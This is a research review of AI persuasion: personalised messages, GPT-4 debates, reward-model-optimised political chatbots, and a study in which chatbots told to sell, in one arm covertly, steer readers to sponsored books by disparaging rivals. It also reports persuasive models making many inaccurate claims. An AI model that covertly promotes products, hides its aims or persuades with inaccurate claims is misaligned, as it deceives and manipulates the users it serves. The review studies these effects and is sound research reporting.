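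It isn't clear that AI tailoring produced the gain. The AI-written posts were the same in both experiments, and the donation figures combine them with the human-written ones. The participants and the human writers changed. In the first experiment, the writers were students and graduates with training in behavioural science, while in the second they were ordinary Americans who wrote their tailored posts for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. The second group's tailored posts received more likes than its generic ones. Among the AI-written posts, tailored and generic versions received similar numbers of likes and almost identical ratings for persuasiveness (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, compared with 4.55 for wrongly tailored ones). This suggests that the human writers were responsible for the gain, but the effect of tailoring on donations did not clearly differ between human and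 AI posts.

How the model uses personal information can matter as much as whether it has any. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had a version of Meta's Llama 2 write replies to toxic comments on Reddit. Two groups of online workers, 2,444 and 2,353 people, judged the replies. The first group rated a reply as more likely to persuade the toxic commenter when the model had seen the preceding messages and ten of that person's earlier comments than when it had seen only the toxic comment. Four other versions, which used personal information, knowledge of the community or both, did worse than the generic reply.

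The personal information was not the main cause of those failures. The researchers had given the four weaker versions extra training on example replies or Reddit conversations, and these versions often produced very short replies that didn't ask the commenter to behave differently. One of them left out this request in 91% of its replies, while the model without the extra training never left it out when given the same information. Even the successful replies are limited evidence, because the judges were guessing how somebody else would react.

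### Matching human writers, then beating them

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written adverts with human-written ones in two studies. In the first, GPT-3.5 wrote one-line adverts for an imaginary phone, aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism. Four hundred participants chose between these and human-written adverts aimed at the same traits. They chose the AI adverts 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie.

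Matching helped with open people, who rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the AI advert written for them, compared with 3.69 among other participants. Neurotic people gave a lower rating after seeing theirs than other participants did (3.77 compared with 4.15), though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that anxious people may become more cautious when an advert plays on their fears. If so, the sleep-aid company could lose some sales by reminding worried customers that they sleep badly.

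The second study used four broad methods of persuasion instead of tailoring: expert authority, popularity, rational argument and scarcity. Eight hundred people each chose between a human-made advert and an AI-made one using the same method. They preferred the AI advert 59.1% of the time overall. The figure was 63.0% for authority and 62.5% for popularity, but only 51.5% for scarcity, where participants tended to distrust the urgency whether a human or an AI had written the advert.

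Neither study compared a tailored AI advert with a generic AI advert, so the results don't show that broad appeals work better than tailored ones. The second study also used newer models, including GPT-5, and added AI-generated pictures, which participants praised as well as the words. One of the researchers also picked the best output from several. Any of these changes could explain the larger lead in the second study.

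### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that tailoring improves people's opinion of a message more than it changes their opinion of the subject. Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, so ratings track these outcomes, but only loosely.

One of the sub-studies by Matz and colleagues supports this explanation. Each of its 320 participants saw one iPhone advert and one speech about climate change. They rated both as more effective when the message matched them, but the match made no clear difference to how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician. But the explanation can't account for why tailoring raised the amount people said they would pay for the trip to Rome, or why it raised real donations in the second charity experiment, where the ratings of AI posts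 hardly moved.

In a letter, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz offered another explanation for the null result. They argued that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts, while Teeny and Matz's own research used richer psychological characteristics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that other methods might produce a gain. But they argued that party, race and age strongly shape political opinions, and that campaigns have these facts but rarely know a voter's personality.

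The evidence for the psychological explanation is weak. One of the two charity studies found a gain using only age, gender, politics and religiosity. Matching messages to agreeableness or neuroticism has failed, as has matching exercise adverts to whether people mainly seek gains or avoid losses. The two categories also overlap, since Matz and colleagues matched some climate appeals to political ideology, which was one of the ten facts used in the null study.

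There is also little sign that a fuller profile helps. Hackenburg and Margetts found that each additional fact added 0.13 of a point, which could be due to chance, and that messages using nine facts did no better than messages using one. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several personality traits at once, it wrote adverts with one sentence for each trait in turn, so they went back to using one trait. A newer model might combine traits better, but settling the argument would require testing personality and demographics on the same readers with the same topic, and none of these studies did that.

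The subject of the message may matter more, though the important difference doesn't seem to be between products and politics. The trip to Rome and the sneakers are both products, and tailoring clearly helped only with the trip. Matz and colleagues suggest that a holiday offers more to tailor. ChatGPT could truthfully promise nightlife to an extravert and museums to someone curious, whereas most buyers want sneakers for the same few reasons. The same could be true of sanctions on China, where the generic argument beat the tailored one by almost five points. If so, tailoring should help most when different readers have different good reasons to say yes. This fits the smartwatch experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which the artistic version left out many of the reasons people buy a watch. It is still a guess, because no study here varied only the range of available reasons.

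The strength of the generic message is the explanation that fits the most studies. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to act as a political persuasion expert and choose its arguments strategically, even when it knew nothing about the reader. The generic prompt for the trip to Rome was just "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome". In the examples Matz and colleagues print, the generic advert has about 70 words and the three tailored ones have between 94 and 121. Four examples are too few to establish the average length, but some of the tailored adverts' advantage may have come from giving readers more to like about Rome. In the charity experiments, the tailored and generic posts had the same character limit and almost the same instructions, and the AI versions received practically equal ratings.

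The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, published in December 2025, found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. That finding rests almost entirely on untailored messages. A tailored AI message therefore has to improve on a generic one that is, on average, already about as persuasive as what a person would produce.

The meta-analysis can't show whether tailoring achieves that improvement. The researchers included only studies that compared AI with humans, which excluded experiments comparing two AI messages, such as the one by Hackenburg and Margetts. Only one of the 12 estimates involved personalisation, and it came from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which people debated with the model. The meta-analysis therefore contains no estimate for a tailored one-way message. Hölbling and colleagues found large differences between studies, but with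 only one personalised estimate they could not test whether personalisation was among the causes.

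## Does a chatbot persuade better when it knows the person?

Personal information probably makes a chatbot more persuasive about politics, but only slightly. In the one experiment large enough to measure such a small effect, personal information moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. The much larger figure that some researchers quote, 81%, comes from comparing a chatbot with human debaters, so it doesn't measure what the personal information added.

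### Debating GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) first described the debate experiment in a working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, and published the final results a year later in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 people in the United States and asked each for their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. They then chose at random whether each participant would debate a human or GPT-4, and whether that opponent would see this information. This gave four kinds of debate, with 150 of each.

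Each pair debated one of 30 topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue. Participants had about ten minutes to write an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. When it had the six facts, they also instructed it to use them "astutely" to convince its opponent.

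Participants rated their agreement with the proposition (A) from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers reversed some of the scores so that a higher one always meant being closer to the opponent's view:

Ã = 6 − A for people who argued in favour, and Ã = A for people who argued against

Someone who argued for uniforms and went from 4 to 3 therefore moved from 2 to 3 on the new scale. The researchers compared the odds of finishing above each point on the scale, allowing for where people started. The table compares three kinds of debate with the fourth, in which people faced a human who had not seen the facts.

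| Opponent | Odds of ending closer to the opponent's view | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | 81.2% higher | 26.0% to 160.7% higher |
| GPT-4 without them | 21.9% higher | 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher |
| Human with the six facts | 15.7% lower | 42.2% lower to 23.0% higher |

An odds ratio of 1.812 means that, leaving ties aside, GPT-4 with facts about the person had a 64.4% chance (1.812 divided by 2.812) of being more persuasive than the human. The working paper, written when 40 debates were still missing, put the increase in odds at 81.7% rather than 81.2%.

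The first two rows both compare GPT-4 with humans, so they don't directly measure what the six facts added. GPT-4's estimated advantage was nearly four times as large with the facts, but the estimate in the second row is very uncertain. When GPT-4 with the facts is compared with GPT-4 without them, the odds are 48.7% higher, but the confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07), so the difference could be due to chance. The published article had called it statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that result in *Author Correction*, citing a calculation error. They now write that this comparison can't establish whether personalisation gave GPT-4 any additional advantage.

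The experiment doesn't show that the facts were useless, either. By the same arithmetic as before, the best estimate is that GPT-4 with the facts would beat GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%. The range is wide because there were only 150 debates of each kind.

The misreading has persisted since the correction. In October 2026, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, described the result as "an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization" and used it to decide how many participants their own experiment needed. Their description confuses odds with probability and attributes the whole gap between GPT-4 and a human to personalisation.

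Part of that gap exists because people who debated another human moved away from their opponent's view, by 0.22 points on the five-point scale according to the working paper, perhaps because they had just spent ten minutes arguing against it. People who debated GPT-4 when it had the facts about them moved 0.14 points towards its view.

### Half a point out of a hundred

Hackenburg and colleagues had far more data. In three 2025 experiments, they tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. They reported 76,977 participants, but *Science*, which published the study in December 2025, issued a correction about sample size in February 2026. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

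The researchers tried three ways of personalising. In the first experiment, they added the participant's opinion score and explanation of that opinion to the model's prompt. In the second, they gave models extra training on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal information. That information included the opinion score and explanation, along with nine other items, such as age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. In the second and third experiments, they also gave all this information to a reward model, which chose the chatbot's replies.

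The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment) and sent the one with the highest prediction. If h is the conversation so far and x is the personal information, the system sent

m\* = arg max r(mᵢ, h) without personalisation, and

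m\* = arg max r(mᵢ, h, x) with it.

The sleep-aid company chose its adverts in the same way, but the chatbot chooses again at every turn. Even without x, the reward model receives h, which contains everything the person has said. The experiment therefore measured only what personal information adds to h.

Personal information added 0.43 points to an effect that was 8.5 points without it. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. All of those in the table added more than personal information did, except training freely downloadable models to imitate successful conversations. That added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

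| Change to the chatbot | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model choosing replies, freely downloadable models | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |

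A version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9 when a reward model chose among its candidate replies. That at least matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model helped commercial models less, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

The gain from telling the model to use facts is measured against a basic prompt, which only told it to be as persuasive as it could. Two other strategies, which were closer to tailoring, did worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's views before arguing. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

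Many of those claims were wrong. An LLM with web search rated their accuracy, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training, prompt and personalisation moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

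The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model makes more mistakes when it supplies as many facts as it can. This is bad for the people it talks to, because a company or campaign that wants persuasion has little reason to slow the model down and check its claims.

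A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the first experiment still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. These figures cover the effect of the whole conversation, not just the part due to personal information. If the gain from personal information faded at the same rate, less than 0.2 of a point would remain.

### A profile and a conversation together

Argyle and colleagues, whose tailored messages had no clear advantage over generic ones, also tested two kinds of six-turn conversation with GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 argued directly. In the other, it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. In both, the researchers gave GPT-4 the person's details, including religion, income, occupation and party, and told it not to mention them.

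The direct conversation changed opinions about as much as a single generic message. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach and had no clear effect on views about immigration. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments in those interviews, so the result fits the finding that much of the persuasive effect comes from facts. A chatbot that knows the person and listens carefully may still fail to persuade if it offers no new information or arguments.

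This study can't show what the person's details added, because GPT-4 had them in both kinds of conversation. But it does show that a profile and a conversation together were little more persuasive than one generic message. That seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. They say their finding contrasts sharply with smaller studies such as this one.

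The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the American study could have missed a gain of the expected size. Its generic and tailored messages moved opinions by only about 2.5 to 4 points. A conversation that was 41% to 52% more persuasive would have added roughly 1 to 2 points, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2. Argyle and colleagues also used an older model, which may have used the extra turns less effectively.

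### Do people respond alike?

The three studies' findings on personalisation are also compatible. The debate experiment's results are consistent with anything from no gain to a large one. Argyle and colleagues would probably have noticed if tailoring a message had added 2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues, who could measure smaller effects, found a gain of half a point.

Personal information may still have helped more in the debates than in the longer British conversations. GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without the six facts, and Salvi and colleagues suspect the facts affected which issues it raised. Knowing the opponent helps a debater who has only one or two sentences and must choose an argument, whereas a chatbot with up to ten turns can try several and see how the person reacts. Researchers could test this by giving the same chatbot different length limits, with and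 without a profile.

Hackenburg and colleagues have a more general explanation for the small gain, which is that most people respond to the same arguments. Let e(m, x) be the effect of message m on person x. A sender who knows nothing about the audience picks the message with the best average effect. A sender who knows everyone perfectly picks the best message for each person. The gain from perfect tailoring is

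G = averageₓ [ maxₘ e(m, x) ] − maxₘ [ averageₓ e(m, x) ]

If the same message works best on everyone, G is zero. Suppose an argument about cost moves half the public by 10 points and the other half by 8, while an argument about fairness does the reverse. Either argument moves the public by 9 points on average. Giving each person the argument that works better on them would move everyone by 10, so G is 1.

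A real profile is sometimes wrong. If the sender identifies the right argument for 70% of people, the average effect is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 points, a gain of 0.4. A perfect profile would give the same gain if the better argument moved each person by 10 points and the worse one by 9.2. The measured gain of 0.43 could therefore mean either that people respond almost alike, or that they differ more but the chatbot had too little information to use those differences.

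### Would months of private chats help more?

The second possibility is the main objection to the political experiments. A survey can show that someone is a 58-year-old Conservative with a degree, but months of private chats might reveal what she worries about, whom she trusts and which arguments have changed her mind before. Commercial chatbots already have some of this information. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Claude let people enter their occupation, interests and values, and store memories about them to use in later answers.

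Researchers who found little or no gain from personalisation accept that it might work better than their studies showed. Argyle and colleagues say that a hard-to-obtain fact about the person, or repeated contact, might make a message more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that their null result for written messages might be a lower bound on what LLMs can do.

Long use could also change how people feel about the chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes earlier research in which personalisation made people more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool. People may give more weight to a friend's advice, but *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which matching a system's style to the user's personality improved the user's impression of it without making it more persuasive.

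A good reply to the objection is that Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models each person's own explanation of their opinion, as well as demographic facts. If someone opposes a housing development because of the traffic, that reason is probably the most useful thing a persuader could know, and learning which films they like would add little. Even so, no method of personalising added more than a point.

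But she would probably have mentioned the traffic anyway, and the chatbot without her profile could then have answered the same objection a minute later. That would make the profile look less useful than it was. The experiment is weaker evidence about information that matters but would not come up in a nine-minute conversation, such as a debt she is hiding from her family.

More information also helps only if the model can use it. In the written-message experiments, GPT-4 did no better with nine facts than with one, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that detailed profiles made LLMs worse at predicting what customers would do. Putting a profile in the prompt, as Salvi and Argyle and their colleagues did, may be a poor way to use it. *Tailored to you* cites a study in which people preferred answers from models trained on users' preferences to answers from models given user information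 in their prompts. That study measured which answers people liked, so it doesn't show which would have changed their minds.

Some evidence that seems to support richer personalisation doesn't isolate its effect. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites personalised chatbot conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. That reduction reflects the whole conversation, including the counter-evidence the chatbot supplied. Measuring what personalisation added would require a comparison with the same conversation without it.

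Private information may matter much more outside politics. Knowing that the widower dreads going to bed hardly helps a chatbot argue about school uniforms, but it could help a great deal in selling him a sleep aid. Political experiments are therefore a weak guide to advertising, where *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured what people chose to buy. Political experiments also can't show whether small gains build up over months of use, which would require field studies.

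Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who have used a chatbot for months and randomly assigning them to talk to a chatbot with their own stored memories, a stranger's memories or no memories. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the chatbot's persuasiveness depends on having details about that particular person or only on having personal details.

Argyle and colleagues could detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points with some 310 people in each group. The smallest detectable difference shrinks only with the square root of the group's size, so the test would need roughly 4,000 to 7,000 people in each group to detect a gain of 0.43 points by the same standard. All of them would have to agree to share their chat histories.

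## Can a chatbot steer what people buy?

A chatbot can strongly steer what people choose if a company has told it to promote particular products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, published in April 2026, 61.2% of people picked a sponsored book after talking to a chatbot that promoted it, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page with sponsored books at the top. The 61.2% figure doesn't apply to the adverts that ChatGPT and other assistants carry today, which work differently.

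### One book in five

Francesco Salvi and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who also worked on the GPT-4 debates, ran this experiment with Alejandro Cuevas. They recruited 2,012 people in the US who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. Participants expected to receive the book they chose.

The researchers' software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and someone who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time. In real advertising, nobody knows so exactly what people would have chosen otherwise. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the difference that promotion makes:

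influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

P is the probability that the user chooses product x, u is the user's preferences and c is the conversation. The term do(π) means a company promotes the product by method π, and do(∅) means it does nothing. In the book experiment, the second probability is about 20%.

About 400 people took part in each of five versions of the task. One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that suggested books five at a time and ran on Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3. In one of these groups, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. They warned one of those three groups about the promotion and labelled those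 books "Sponsored", and in another they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 pp |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
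| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 pp |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made a difference of only 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. The five models did not clearly differ.

The warning and labels lowered the figure by 5.7 points, but this drop could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that their true effect could be anything from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase. They may have helped somewhat, but people still chose sponsored books far more often than chance would predict. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the other three, with new participants, so this comparison is a little less reliable than one within a single randomised study.

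These effects are much larger than the 0.43 points that personal information added in political conversations, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The book figures are shares of people making a choice, and they show the effect of instructing a chatbot to sell. The chatbots could refer to whatever participants said about their tastes, but the experiment had no group in which a persuasive chatbot ignored those tastes, so it can't show how much tailoring contributed.

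People's choice of book was probably also easier to change than their politics. Most people have no settled opinion about novels they haven't read, and they lose little by swapping one thriller for another. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, so the chatbot supplied much of what they knew about their options.

### Who noticed?

After choosing, participants said whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. Each person's detection score was the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of people reported some bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. The other 77.7% reported no bias and scored zero, so the overall score was 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801).

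The 35.1% score in the labelled group is harder to interpret, since those participants had seen which books were sponsored. The researchers suspect that many saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Someone could know that a publisher paid to promote a book and still believe the chatbot was recommending it on its merits. If so, larger labels might not help much.

### A book or a dollar

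The researchers then offered participants $1 in place of the book. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everybody had taken the money. In the main experiment, between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no clear differences between groups. The researchers argue that the chatbots must have created real conviction, because people would otherwise have given up the books they had been talked into choosing.

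That may overstate the chatbots' effect. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and roughly two-thirds of people in every group preferred a dollar to their book, so few can have wanted it much. Talking to a chatbot did not make people keener to keep their choice, though the researchers had predicted it would. People who used a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than those who searched, but were no more confident that the book suited them.

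A seller benefits from changing which book people choose, even if they want it no more than they would have wanted another. Suppose people keep sponsored and other books equally often, about a third of the time. Then about 20% of the people who used the persuasive chatbot would end up with a sponsored book, compared with 7% or 8% of those who used the search page. The additional sponsored books would replace other books that people would have kept.

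Finally, the researchers told everyone which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one-seventh, in each of the three persuasion groups. The drop was just as large among people who had already seen the warning and labels. The researchers think these people learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. In the debriefing, the researchers also described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which could itself put people off a book.

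### Talking down the rivals

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers had three LLMs check every book description for eleven tactics and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. For each conversation, they calculated

Δ = (share of sponsored books described with the tactic) − (share of other books described with it)

A Δ of zero means the chatbot treated both kinds of book alike. The table shows the average Δ for the openly persuasive chatbot without labels. The last column gives an estimate of how much more often people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot used a tactic entirely one-sidedly than when it treated all the books alike. This estimate uses data from all three persuasion groups.

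| Tactic | Average Δ | Associated rise in sponsored choices |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | +96 pp | No clear association |
| Linking the book to the person's tastes | +65 pp | 11.8 pp |
| Caveats and warnings | −55 pp | 20.9 pp |
| Flat, minimal description | −42 pp | 18.9 pp |

The minus signs mean that the chatbots used caveats and flat descriptions mostly against unsponsored books. They also wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Outright false claims in a book's favour were rare. A chatbot selling the sleep aid could do much the same by calling one rival "an antihistamine tablet", mentioning that another leaves some people groggy, and giving its sponsor's tablet a full paragraph. The customer might take the remark about grogginess as a sign of honesty.

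The last column shows associations, not whether a tactic caused anyone's choice, because the chatbots chose their tactics during each conversation. A reader who talks at length about favourite novels gives a chatbot more to personalise with, and may also be readier to take its advice. The first row doesn't show that praise is useless, because the chatbots praised sponsored books so consistently that there were few conversations without praise to compare.

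The group with the concealed sales pitch provides a little more evidence. When the researchers told the chatbots to hide their aim, the gap in personalisation fell from 65 to 33 points and the gap in flat descriptions from 42 to 8. People also chose sponsored books less often, and the researchers estimate from their model that the change in tactics accounts for 11.8 of the 20.5 points lost. But several tactics changed at once, so they can't isolate the effect of any one. To do that, researchers would have to tell some chatbots to use a tactic and others to avoid it.

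The experiment tested one kind of cheap product in a single session, with a median length of about 11 minutes. People spending their own money on a mattress or an insurance policy might check what a chatbot tells them. Over months of use, they might come to trust it more or grow wary of it. Choosing the sponsored books at random could also have made the effect smaller than it would be in practice, because a real advertiser would try to promote each book to the readers most likely to enjoy it.

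### Adverts woven into answers

An earlier experiment tested adverts that did draw on a profile. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 that inferred users' interests, demographics and personality from their messages. It matched the conversation to one of 576 topics, picked one of ten products for that topic at random, and worked the product into its answer. A user planning a holiday might get an itinerary that featured a particular travel company.

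The 179 participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, believing that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some saw no adverts, some saw unlabelled adverts, and some saw adverts in answers with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. The link opened an explanation of the advert and the profile behind it.

Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of people shown adverts noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were adverts. One said the chatbot "felt like it was just giving suggestions". Of the 58 people who had the "Sponsored" link, about half said they hadn't noticed it, and at most four clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot itself to stop showing adverts, which suggests that users expect to control a chatbot by talking to it.

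People who saw GPT-4o's unlabelled adverts gave the highest ratings of any group for credibility, helpfulness and relevance, perhaps because naming a product makes advice seem more concrete. When the adverts were labelled, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, and were less inclined to follow its suggestions.

In the book experiment, by contrast, labels had no clear effect on what people chose. The two results are compatible, since people can think less of a chatbot and still take its advice. In the experiment with heart-rate sensors, disclosure similarly lowered the chatbot's ratings without clearly weakening its effect on opinions. Tang and colleagues didn't measure purchases, and each of their groups had only about 30 people. None of the groups saw adverts chosen without a profile, so the results can't show whether personalisation made the adverts more effective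 or harder to spot.

Their chatbot also advertised nearly eight times per conversation. A commercial service would probably advertise less often, which might make the adverts less annoying and harder to notice.

An advert's position also affects how people respond to it. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) made four versions of each of 258 conversations, with the same advert before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, and collected 18,576 human judgements on pairs of these versions. People tended to like the more visible positions less, and labelling the advert shifted their preference towards the end of the answer. The judges said which advert they would be more likely to click, but the researchers did not observe real clicks.

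### What ChatGPT's adverts do

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026. It labels them as sponsored and keeps them visually separate from the answer, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the adverts were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. The rules below come from OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, which it updates as the service changes.

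ChatGPT may show adverts below its answers to people on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI is also testing adverts with several images that appear while ChatGPT generates a picture. The system chooses adverts using the current conversation and basic facts such as the user's general location and language. If the user has personalisation switched on, the system can also use past chats, stored memories and earlier responses to adverts. Advertisers receive only combined figures, such as total views and clicks, not the chats.

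Users can hide an advert, ask why they are seeing it, delete their advertising data or turn personalisation off. With personalisation off, the system still shows adverts based on the current conversation. To avoid adverts, people can pay for a higher plan or accept fewer messages and features on the free one. Personalised adverts were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

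OpenAI says it shows no adverts to users it identifies as under 18, either from the age on their account or from a prediction based on signals such as the times of day they use ChatGPT and the subjects they discuss. Adverts are not supposed to appear near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and OpenAI does not accept political advertising. Some health and financial companies can advertise if they meet stricter conditions.

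Under these rules, the sleep-aid company might qualify as an advertiser, but its advert should not appear when the widower tells ChatGPT that he dreads going to bed. It might appear when the nurse asks how to darken a bedroom, if the system doesn't treat this as a health question. The rule on sensitive topics covers where an advert appears, but the help page doesn't say whether the widower's late-night chats could influence which adverts he sees a week later, when he asks for recipes for one.

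When several adverts are eligible, OpenAI holds an auction that factors in price and relevance, and what the winner pays depends on the runner-up. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom LLM that infers what a user wants over several messages and runs the auction. In a textbook version, each advertiser's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance. Suppose the sleep-aid company bids $2.00 per click with a relevance of 0.5, and a curtain shop bids $1.50 with a relevance of 0.8. The curtain shop wins by 1.2 to 1.0 and pays $1.25 per click, the lowest bid that would have matched its rival's score (1.0 ÷ 0.8).

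The system picks from adverts that companies have already submitted, but it can learn which ones sell. Advertisers can send OpenAI data about purchases that follow a click, and OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* says such signals help match adverts to people.

### How far this is from 61.2%

OpenAI promises that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says adverts run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape or rank its responses. In the book experiment, by contrast, the same chatbot advised people and sold to them, and it could criticise every book that competed with the sponsored one.

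ChatGPT shows labelled adverts below answers that the advertisers have no part in, and none of the five groups saw adverts presented this way. The closest was the group whose chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 26.8% of that group chose a sponsored book. But those books had no label and were among the chatbot's own recommendations. The group that saw labels is also a poor match, because its chatbot actively promoted the labelled products.

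Early business results don't settle how well ChatGPT's adverts work. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a measurement firm found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer attributed to ChatGPT adverts than for each one attributed to search adverts. Some of those customers might have joined anyway. OpenAI is working with other firms on experiments that compare sales in different places, which would give a better estimate of how many sales the adverts add.

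Outsiders have no direct way to check OpenAI's promise about answers. They could put the same shopping questions to free and paid accounts many times and compare the recommendations, but this would only detect influence that differed between the plans. OpenAI also has a growing financial interest in advertising. Its finance chief said in early December that ChatGPT adverts were earning money at a rate of $3 billion a year after a Cyber Monday spike, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI's promise does not bind a shop that builds its own chatbot, and such a shop could make a neutral assistant persuasive just by changing its instructions, as the researchers did in the book experiment.

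### Other assistants

Qiu and Mei reviewed the companies' own documents in May 2026 and found none that described selling advertisers a place in the text of an answer. Microsoft's Copilot showed adverts below the answer, introduced by what Microsoft calls an "ad voice", which explains how the advert relates to the conversation. This comes closer to tailoring than a standard advert does and resembles the personalisation tactic in the book experiment, though without the criticism of rivals.

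Google places adverts above, below and, in some countries, within the AI summaries on its search page. In October 2026, according to *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026), Google extended labelled adverts in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and announced adverts on follow-up questions in the US. *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the follow-up adverts were in use in early November. That month, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) described a single answer with four sponsored placements.

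The Gemini app had no adverts in early December, but Google was preparing for them. Horne (2026) reports in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that Google DeepMind was recruiting an engineering director to develop adverts that use context from several messages. Meta uses conversations with Meta AI to choose adverts on Facebook and Instagram, and has given the assistant a shopping mode. As of May, the company had not disclosed any paid placement in the assistant's answers.

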